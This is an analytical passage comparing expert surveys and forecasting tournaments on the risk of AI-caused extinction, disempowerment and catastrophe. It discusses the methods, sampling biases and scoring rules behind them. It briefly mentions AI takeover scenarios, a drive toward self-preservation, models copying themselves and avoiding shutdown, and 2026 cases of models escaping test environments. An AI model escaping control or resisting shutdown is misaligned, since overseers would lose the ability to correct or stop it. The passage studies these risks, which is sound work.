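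Extinction may be a small part of what the attendees fear. One of them put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but thought disempowerment a serious possibility. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has guessed that an AI takeover would have about a 25 percent chance of causing literal extinction within 300 years. If the summit's median of 25 percent were entirely the probability of an AI takeover, and his guess were right, the probability of extinction would be 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6 percent, and part of that would be for extinction after 2100.

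People usually go into this work because they already think the danger deserves their careers. Someone who studied the argument and came out at 0.1 percent would probably have found another job, so even a survey with a 100 percent response rate would miss them. Most sciences have less of this problem, since a geologist who thinks big earthquakes are rarer than her colleagues do is still a geologist. The organisers warned that their sample probably leaned towards concern. One critic from within the field complained that they had invited people partly for agreeing with a particular set of ideas, and had given them essays by leading proponents of those ideas to read. An organiser accepted that the effect was real but thought it smaller than the critic did, because many people had probably answered before reading the essays.

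The specialists have also studied the subject more than anyone else, which could explain their high estimates. The gap between theorists and technical researchers in the 2012/13 poll is hard to interpret for the same reason.

An earlier group with similar interests gave a much lower figure. In July 2008, participants in an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks filled in an informal survey about disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports a median of 5 percent for the extinction of humanity by superintelligent AI and 19 percent for extinction from all causes. Unlike most later surveys, this one had a question about extinction alone and set a date. The median for AI killing at least a billion people was also 5 percent. For nuclear war, the median fell from 10 percent for at least a billion deaths to 1 percent for extinction. Participants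 seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everybody.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the numbers cautiously. They left out blank answers, but some people may have left a box blank to mean zero, which would make the medians too high. The 2026 question added disempowerment and every other cause, so the rise from 5 percent in 2008 to 25 percent in 2026 does not show that specialists became five times as worried.

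### Two surveys of much the same people in 2021

In May 2021 an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation behind *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI at OpenAI, DeepMind, a major funder and several research institutes. Of these, 44 replied. One question was how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30 percent and the mean was about 40 percent.

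The question covers far more than extinction because, as one respondent pointed out, a future could be much better than the present and still drastically worse than the best one available. The sample also included five people from the Institute itself, roughly a ninth of the respondents, whose mean was 80 percent. Without them, the overall mean would have been about 35 percent, five points lower.

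At about the same time, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett sent their own survey, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, to 135 researchers and got 75 replies. They asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, including those involving deliberate misuse. The other survey's question did not include misuse, so this one should, if anything, have produced higher numbers. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 23 percent.

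The people involved suggested several explanations for the difference. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett had written to a wider range of institutes, and only one of their respondents was known to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They also offered a list of percentages to choose from, with 14 options below 10 percent and two above 90, which may have made low answers look normal. The other questionnaire left a blank space for the answer, and its sender was known to think the risk high. The phrase "drastically less than it could have been" may also sound more likely than "existential catastrophe". Nobody tested these explanations, but the surveys' medians differ by a factor of three even though both went to specialists, many of them at the same institutes, which suggests that the choice of specialists and the layout of the form can matter a great deal.

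Carlier, Clarke and Schuett also asked about the next 50 years. The median answer fell to 5 percent and the mean to 12 percent, about half the figures for the question with no time limit. Few surveys of specialists have asked about a period closer to the 30 years in the best-known warnings.

Even people in the field can misjudge what their colleagues believe. Before the first 2021 survey, its author predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10 percent. Of the 19 such researchers who responded, 11 (58 percent) did.

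### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

If specialists worry because they have studied the arguments, then ordinary AI researchers who know the arguments better should worry more than those who don't. Field (2025) looked for this link in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds of those who replied were academics and about a tenth were safety researchers, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that paid for the survey.

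Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found that they tended to fall into two groups. One group sees AI as a controllable tool. Its members think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group sees future AI as an uncontrollable agent, expects advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and wants researchers to take catastrophe seriously.

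These are tendencies more than camps, because Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other (0.25² = 0.0625), so plenty of people must hold some beliefs from each group.

Seventy-eight percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least about a fifth of them must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, just as someone can think structural engineers should be concerned about bridges collapsing and also think newspapers exaggerate the danger. The 78 percent endorsed a professional duty, which is little evidence of how likely they thought a catastrophe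 was.

Field also asked how well people knew some ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any final goal gives a system reason to protect itself and gain resources. Field writes in his abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it, but in his detailed results, 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and the rest knew a little. Most of these researchers were unfamiliar with a central part of the argument for extinction, though more of them had heard of it than the abstract suggests.

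The people who knew it better were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated (correlation −0.23) or to believe that we can always switch AI off (−0.30). The pattern was similar for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15 percent thought we could always switch AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

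Field partly tested whether knowledge causes concern, in the only part of the survey that could have shown cause and effect. He gave each respondent one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *Wired* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, did not mention extinction and served as a comparison. People became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the texts had similar effects. This does not refute the idea that knowledge causes concern, since only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, and people learn far less from five minutes with an extract than from a year with the literature.

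Concern may instead lead people to the literature. Safety researchers chose their work because they were worried, and they learned the field's vocabulary by doing it. They alone could produce much of the −0.23 correlation that Field found. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, against about 3.3 for everyone else. If they also scored two points higher on familiarity with instrumental convergence, which is a guess, the whole sample would show a correlation of around −0.16 even if knowledge and concern were unrelated among everyone else. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would be a simple check.

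People who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly advanced tool in machine learning, were more likely to agree that human-beating AI "is too far away to be worth worrying about". The correlation was 0.28, slightly stronger than the one between knowledge of instrumental convergence and the belief that the risks are overstated. Neither correlation shows that one side is ignorant, because both would appear if people learn most about the things they already find important. If the second were taken as evidence that sceptics don't know safety research, sceptics could use the first to argue that worriers don't know machine learning.

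Both processes probably happen. A survey could separate them by following the same students for several years and asking about their views before and after they encountered the arguments.

### What worries researchers most

The surveys described so far put roughly the same question to different groups. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which a University College London team instead asked ordinary AI researchers an open question that did not mention extinction: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had recently published papers on AI. They analysed 4,260 replies, about 4 percent of the number invited. Their stated response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who began the questionnaire.

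Of the 3,718 people who answered the open question, 3.4 percent named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse through error or bad judgement (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and lost jobs (7.1). Another 5.1 percent were most worried about hype. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam and her colleagues sorted the answers by hand after trying to do it with software. They found that existential risk came up about as often in industry as in universities.

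Karanam answers the question in her title with "Our survey suggests not", which goes too far. All 3,718 respondents could have put the risk of extinction at 5 percent and nearly all still named something else as their greatest worry, because misinformation and job losses seem close to certain and are already happening. Someone could also give extinction a probability of 1 percent and name it as their greatest worry because so much is at stake. The median risk estimate of 5 percent and the 3 percent share who named extinction measure different things, so neither can be converted into the other.

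The 3 percent also depends on how the team defined its categories. A further 4.0 percent of answers concerned alignment and control, 2.0 percent superintelligent or sentient systems, 1.6 percent AI being unsafe in some unspecified way, and 1.0 percent disempowerment. Adding these to the 3 percent for existential risk gives 12 percent. That is an upper limit, since one answer could fall into up to three categories and some of these people may not have been thinking of a catastrophe.

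There is still some tension between the two surveys. A 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, and anyone who believed that and weighed dangers by expected deaths would find it hard to leave extinction off a list of worries. Extinction was rarely listed, which may suggest that many ESPAI respondents came up with their 5 percent when asked and gave it little thought afterwards. This is weak evidence, because few people worry in proportion to expected deaths.

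O'Donovan and colleagues think surveys should not ask researchers for such probabilities. They argue that asking treats scientists as if their expertise let them see the future, and that the resulting figure hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science. They add that people who do not see the matter as a question of extinction cannot say so, and that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk. Some respondents came to similar conclusions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, told Scientific American that he regretted taking part in ESPAI because it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen or what the AI could do.

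The objection about expertise is strong, since knowing how to train a neural network does not mean knowing how civilisations end. The complaint about hidden uncertainty is weaker, because a probability already expresses uncertainty and ESPAI's published spread shows a good deal of disagreement. Quoting only the median hides that disagreement. The open question also hides information, because it asked for only one worry and so cannot show whether the other 96 percent considered extinction a close second or did not take it seriously.

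Katja Grace replied in Scientific American that people need to know whether AI researchers take existential risk seriously, and that at least one survey should ask them. That seems reasonable, and so does asking in more than one way. Many researchers in ESPAI did not rule out extinction when asked about it, but few in the London survey raised it themselves.

In London, respondents' worries differed depending on whether they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. About half (51 percent) agreed that it was. Of these, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of the other respondents. Hype worried 2 percent of those who agreed and 10 percent of the others.

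### Whether present methods lead to AGI, and AI that does AI research

Some surveys of researchers cover only one step in the argument for extinction. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published one in a March 2025 report. A panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote the report, and 475 others answered its survey, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). About 67 percent of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19 percent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025).

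Of those who answered the AAAI survey's question, 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The question concerns the route to AGI and not its consequences, so the result does not show that experts dismiss the danger, though writers sometimes cite it as evidence that they do. In Field's survey, only 27 percent agreed that existing methods can produce AGI. A researcher who believes that AGI is inevitable, that it will take new ideas, and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe would agree with the majority in all three surveys. The AAAI respondents answered before the advances of 2026, and some may have changed their minds about scaling since then.

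The AAAI survey also asked respondents to choose between designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits and pursuing AGI directly, and 77 percent chose the first option. Few people would oppose an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and someone worried about biased hiring software would choose it as readily as someone worried about extinction.

Interviews can show the reasoning behind such answers, but their samples are small. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that do AI research. The fear is that systems designing their own successors could speed up progress far beyond people's ability to control it. Twenty of the 25 called this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would make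 other AI risks worse by leaving governments and companies less time to adapt.

The 80 percent does not measure opinion in the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they found through searches for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and similar terms, related conference workshops, personal contacts and recommendations. Most people who write about self-improving AI presumably think it matters. Eleven of the 25 interviewees were current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers looked for sceptics, but only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself in this way.

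The interviews are more useful for explaining why opinion differs between workplaces. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said that they had seen earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong, and that their managers encouraged discussion of the subject. Some said that academics who raised it could lose funding or look like crackpots. Others pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. If these accounts are right, social pressure leads academics to speak more cautiously and company researchers to speak more boldly. A survey's result will then depend partly on how many respondents work in each place. In the London survey, 77 percent worked in universities or research organisations.

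### Catastrophic harm by 2030

Some of the highest recent percentages come from a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that each might cause over the following five years.

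Assuming governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, had the highest mean estimate, at 21.5 percent. The mean for cyberattacks and weapons was 21.0 percent. Misalignment, the category closest to the usual argument for extinction, had a mean of about 17 percent, which fell to 9 percent if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions.

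"Catastrophic" harm here could fall far short of extinction. It meant, for example, more than a million deaths (about one person in 8,000), more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy as examples of intangible damage. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from 10 billion dollars because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. An expert could expect catastrophic harm from false information, which got 12.8 percent, without expecting anybody to die of it. In forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01 and 0.35 percent.

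The 24 percentages should not be added up. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. If all 18 could happen only through the same event, it would be 10 percent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they expect the risks to be correlated. Each expert rated only the risks within their expertise, so the number of answers per risk varied from 34 to 163.

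That arrangement brings in people who know each subject, but also those most likely to be alarmed by it. Saeri and colleagues defined an expert as someone with substantial knowledge of AI's harms, and some participants had put themselves forward. The researchers acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts.

Every expert also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but only twentieth for expected severity. Only people with relevant expertise rated severity, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that asking people what concerns them most can produce a different ranking from asking how much harm they expect.

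Others who report the study tend to leave out its definition of harm. University of Queensland (2026) announced that the experts saw at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI over the next five years. In September 2026 Scribner used a chart of the study's five most severe risks to illustrate an article on how AI could kill everyone. Readers could easily have mistaken 21.5 percent for a probability of extinction by 2030, which the experts did not estimate.

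### The surveys compared

Only the 2008 survey in this table gives a probability of extinction alone. The last five rows either leave extinction out or group it with other things, and of those five, only the last is a probability.

| Survey | Group | Question | Time span | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Participants in a conference on catastrophic risks | Probability that superintelligent AI causes extinction | Before 2100 | Median 5% |
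| Two-question survey, 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | Probability that the future is drastically less valuable because AI does not do what its deployers want | None | Median 30%, mean about 40% |
| *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021 | 75 researchers on AI risk | Probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI | None | Median 10%, mean 23% |
| The same | The same | The same | 50 years | Median 5%, mean 12% |
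| ESPAI, 2023 | 655 AI researchers | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI | 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| Summit survey, 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Field, published 2025 | 111 AI experts | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | None | 78% agree |
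| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 3,718 AI researchers | What one thing worries you most? | None | 3.4% name existential risk |
| AAAI, published 2025 | 475 AI researchers and students | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | None | 76% say unlikely or very unlikely |
| Field and colleagues, 2025 | 25 researchers, many of whom study self-improving AI | Views on the risks of automated AI research | None | 20 of 25 call it one of the most severe and urgent risks |
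| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | 272 experts on AI risk, each rating some of the risks | Probability of catastrophic harm, such as a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, from dangerous capabilities | 2025–2030 | Mean 21.5% |

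## Forecasting tournaments and the attempt to settle the disagreement

In a forecasting tournament, participants spend weeks or months on the questions, whereas most people who answer a survey do so alone, in a few minutes, and never learn how good their answers were. Participants give their reasons, read other people's predictions and reasons, argue, and revise. The organisers reward accuracy, and sometimes also arguments that help others to be accurate. If researchers disagree about extinction mainly because they have not thought hard about it or have not heard the other side, a tournament should bring their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers work with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, tried this in 2022 and again in 2023.

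### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 80 experts on dangers such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's reasoning before settling on their final forecasts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed the rewards to encourage both accurate predictions and written explanations that improved other people's predictions.

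Unlike most of the surveys, the tournament had separate questions about extinction and about lesser disasters. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. A catastrophe meant that more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. These are the median probabilities that AI would cause each one:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
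| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The forecasts for 2050 covered 28 years, so they address the claim that AI could kill everyone within about 30 years more directly than any of the large surveys do. The typical AI expert in the tournament put that risk at about 1 percent, a tenth or less of the figure Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2024. Only 29 experts answered the question, but they had months to think about it.

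The two groups disagreed most about the near future. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters', compared with 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. Individual estimates differed far more than the group medians did. Among participants who gave a nonzero answer for 2100, about one in twenty put the risk of extinction at 37 percent or more, and about one in twenty put it below one in a million.

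Some discussions quote a slightly higher figure for the experts, such as the 3.9 percent for extinction by 2100 in the forum post *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*. The institute's own later account, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives 3 percent.

### How to reward a forecast of extinction

Organisers of a tournament usually wait for the outcome and then score the forecasts. One common rule gives each forecaster a penalty equal to the square of the difference between her stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a participant believes the probability of human extinction by 2100 is 20 percent, and says so. If humanity survives, her penalty is 0.2² = 0.04, whereas an answer of 0 would have had no penalty. If humanity dies out, her honest answer would score better than an answer of 0, but nobody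 would be left to pay her. Under this rule, anyone who wants the prize money should answer 0, whatever she believes. Even if humanity survives, she would have to wait until 2100 to be paid.

For its long-run questions, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, a method that *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes as challenging top forecasters "to predict each other's judgments". The organisers can score such predictions as soon as the tournament ends. If all the forecasters are trying to get the right answer from roughly the same evidence, a participant who works it out will also have a good idea of what the others will say.

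Reciprocal scoring works less well for a forecaster who knows something the others don't. If she thinks the risk is 20 percent but expects everyone else to say 1 percent, she scores best by predicting 1 percent. The prizes for persuasive explanations partly remedied this by giving her a reason to share what she knew. But if the whole group makes the same mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters who predict it.

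Participants who did best under reciprocal scoring also tended to give the lowest probabilities for AI risk. This could mean that better forecasters worry less. But superforecasters were the larger group and gave low answers, so participants who think like them may have found it easier to predict what they would say.

### Why the argument changed so little

The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead both groups to similar estimates. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander reports that this did not happen. He suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months, in which they also discussed a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them.

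Participants also had complaints. Peter McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He admitted that he had spent so long among people who took AI seriously that he was unprepared to argue with intelligent people who thought recent progress was mostly hype. Damien Laird saw comments and messages decline as the tournament went on.

The groups also had few near-term disagreements that events could settle. The experts expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected this in 2035, a small difference compared with their disagreement over extinction. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, although superforecasters underestimated AI progress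 more.

Even an open-minded sceptic should not expect to change her estimate much. If she puts the risk at 0.1 percent, she cannot consistently think there is more than a one-in-ten chance that she will later put it at 1 percent, because a one-in-ten chance of 1 percent already accounts for her whole present estimate (0.1 × 1 percent = 0.1 percent). Only something that surprised her could change her estimate a lot, and a discussion in 2022 could supply arguments but hardly any new facts about what AI would do.

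### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

In April and May 2023 the institute tested whether closer contact would help. It recruited 22 people to spend eight weeks on AI alone. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the institute expected to put existential catastrophe above 10 percent. It found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

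The sceptics read background material arguing for the danger and questioned outside specialists, including some from DeepMind. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each tried to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31.

An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or the world economy almost gone. Permanent disempowerment did not count if a large population still lived comfortably. This definition is therefore much closer to extinction than the one in most of the surveys.

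The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 percent at the start to 0.12 percent at the end, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six attributed the change to governments and the public taking the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, the leading language model of the time, so the discussions themselves had even less effect than the change in the medians suggests.

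The gap was smaller for a disaster in which AI killed more than 60 percent of humanity within five years. The medians were 1 percent for the sceptics and 32 percent for the worried group. Some of the sceptics' doubt was clearly about whether anything could kill the last survivors in remote places, but most of the disagreement remained when a large minority could survive.

In a final questionnaire, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against mutual misunderstanding in one part of their report and "strong" evidence in another. "Moderate" seems right, because people can summarise an argument without having thought it through, and some participants complained that the other group misunderstood them.

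### Questions that could change a forecast

The project's main task was to find cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-run risk. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. One was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

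The forecasts of two participants, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Yael and Blake, illustrate how the scoring works. Yael, who was worried, put the probability of existential catastrophe at 22.9 percent, while Blake, a sceptic, put it at 0.2 percent.

| Participant | Chance that the answer is yes | Risk of catastrophe if yes | Risk of catastrophe if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
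| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |

Yael's estimate would rise by 7.6 points after a yes and fall by 3.5 after a no. The institute scores the question by how much of her uncertainty the answer would remove on average. The uncertainty in a probability p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and greatest when p is one half. With logarithms to base 10, Yael's present uncertainty is H(0.229) = 0.2337. Once she knows METR's answer, it will on average be

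0.315 × H(0.305) + 0.685 × H(0.194) = 0.2305.

The difference is 0.0032, or about 1.4 percent of 0.2337. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would reduce her uncertainty from 0.2337 to zero, so METR's answer is worth about 1.4 percent as much to her.

The institute also calculated whether an answer would bring two people closer together. Yael and Blake start 22.7 points apart. After a yes they would be about 30.3 points apart, and after a no, 19.2. Their combined probability of a yes, which the institute gets by averaging their odds geometrically, is 22.2 percent. Their expected distance is then

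0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points,

one point less than before. The institute's own measure uses a logarithmic scale and gives a reduction of 5.35 percent, which it converts to 1.2 points.

This was the best question the project found for reducing disagreement. Yael and Blake should expect to end up closer only because a no is more likely than a yes, and a no would reassure Yael. A yes would be evidence of dangerous abilities and would drive them further apart, because she would become much more worried and he would barely react. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1 to 1 percent after a yes, but gave a yes only a 1 percent chance. The break-outs of 2026 are relevant, but a model that escapes from a test environment has shown only some of the abilities in the question.

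Other questions mattered to only one side. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a theoretical solution, the worried group's median would fall from 25 to 2 percent, while the sceptics' would not change. The sceptics would learn more from signs that lethal technology was advancing, or that an AI system had changed the result of an election on its own initiative. Neither faster economic growth in the United States nor a law requiring tests before release would change the typical member's forecast in either group.

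For both groups, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would learn most if the median superforecaster's estimate of the probability of extinction rose to 5 percent. The worried group would learn most if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, but the typical sceptic would not change their own estimate in response. Participants probably saw such changes as a sign of new evidence, rather than planning to copy their peers.

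The conditional estimates are fragile. Whether an event would make the worried participants more or less worried apparently depended on how long they thought about it. One question was about two separate incidents before 2030 in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. When the worried participants spent about ten minutes on it, their median for existential catastrophe after such incidents was 37 percent, well above their starting point. When they spent about an hour on a slightly different version, their median was 17 percent, well below their starting point.

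### The next thousand years

The groups disagreed much less about whether AI would ever do great harm. Both thought AI would very likely surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the worried group. But when participants estimated the year by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

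The sceptics thought a few important tasks would still need people long after AI could do the rest, as with self-driving cars. They expected robots to lag behind software, which would limit a system's power over the physical world. They also gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop such AI and then decide not to use it widely, compared with 4 percent in the other group.

Participants also considered a set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population, or a severe fall in human well-being.

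| Period | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

The figures in each column do not add up to the total because each is a separate median. Much of the closeness between the totals of 40 and 30 percent comes from covering a longer period and including outcomes that people survive. For extinction caused intentionally by an AI system before 2100, the medians were 12 and 0.02 percent, a 600-fold difference. A sceptic in this project could think AI very dangerous in the long run and still find the warnings about the next 30 years badly exaggerated. Several sceptics regarded their own estimates as alarming, and one wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk".

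### The institute's expert panel in 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing panel, LEAP, that the institute has since set up to answer new questions every few months. The institute defines "expert" broadly. The 277 experts who answered the second round were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

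The ninth round, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, dealt with catastrophic risk. It used the tournament's threshold of more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years, and had participants assume either slow or rapid progress in AI up to 2030. With slow progress, AI remains a capable assistant. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports these medians for the experts:

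| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These probabilities are conditional, so the 10 percent in the bottom row is not an overall forecast. The chance of extinction must be lower still, unless humanity dies out too gradually to meet the five-year threshold. If progress at a pace between slow and rapid carries an intermediate risk, the typical expert's overall estimate for 2050 should be between 1 and 5 percent.

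The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the probability of the same event at 5 percent by 2050 and 12 percent by 2100, without assuming any particular rate of progress. The panel's figures are no higher, even for rapid progress. This does not show that experts have become less worried, because the panel includes many economists and policy researchers, while the tournament's expert group included people who study existential risk professionally. The panel also answered before the hacking incidents and resignations later in 2026.

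Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15 percent chance that a catastrophe from any cause would kill that many people by 2100. The institute also calculated what share of each expert's estimate of total risk came from AI. The median share was about two thirds assuming rapid progress and about 30 percent assuming slow progress.

Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. Their median probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70 percent, compared with 62 percent for the experts and 35 percent for the public.

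### Explanations for the gap

Expertise explains less of the gap than one might expect. AI researchers understand the technology better, while superforecasters have a record of accurate prediction, mostly on political questions less than two years ahead. In one large competition, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Skilled forecasters also do not always give low estimates. Several of the worried participants in 2023 had good public records on short-term questions. *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* drew a reply citing Samotsvety, a successful forecasting team that in September 2022 put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at about 25 percent. A takeover would not necessarily cause extinction, but that figure is still hard to reconcile with the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

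How people came to be in each group must explain part of the gap. The institute chose the 22 participants in 2023 for their opposing views, so the difference between 0.1 and 25 percent does not show how common either view is. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every cause of extinction, including nuclear weapons and diseases, though the difference was largest for AI. Like the attendees of the 2026 summit, many of these experts may have chosen their field because they were worried. Superforecasters earned their title on questions where little usually changes. A habit of expecting little change would make their forecasts more accurate on most such questions but less accurate when there is a real break with the past.

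Background assumptions explain better than selection why the two groups moved so little after hearing each other's case for two months. Sceptics tended to list the things that must all go wrong before everyone dies, while worried participants tended to list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Suppose each list has five steps, and each step has a 50 percent chance if the earlier ones happen. The sceptic gets an extinction risk of 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. The worried forecaster gets about a 3 percent chance of survival, or a 97 percent risk of extinction. Both are equally unsure about every step, and nearly all of their disagreement comes from which outcome they treat as the default.

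The groups also cited different historical evidence. Sceptics pointed out that humanity has existed for hundreds of thousands of years. If the risk of extinction had been 0.1 percent per century, the chance of surviving 3,000 centuries would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the natural risk is probably lower. Worried participants pointed to other species, many of which died out after humans arrived, including large mammals on most continents. One worried participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often this had happened.

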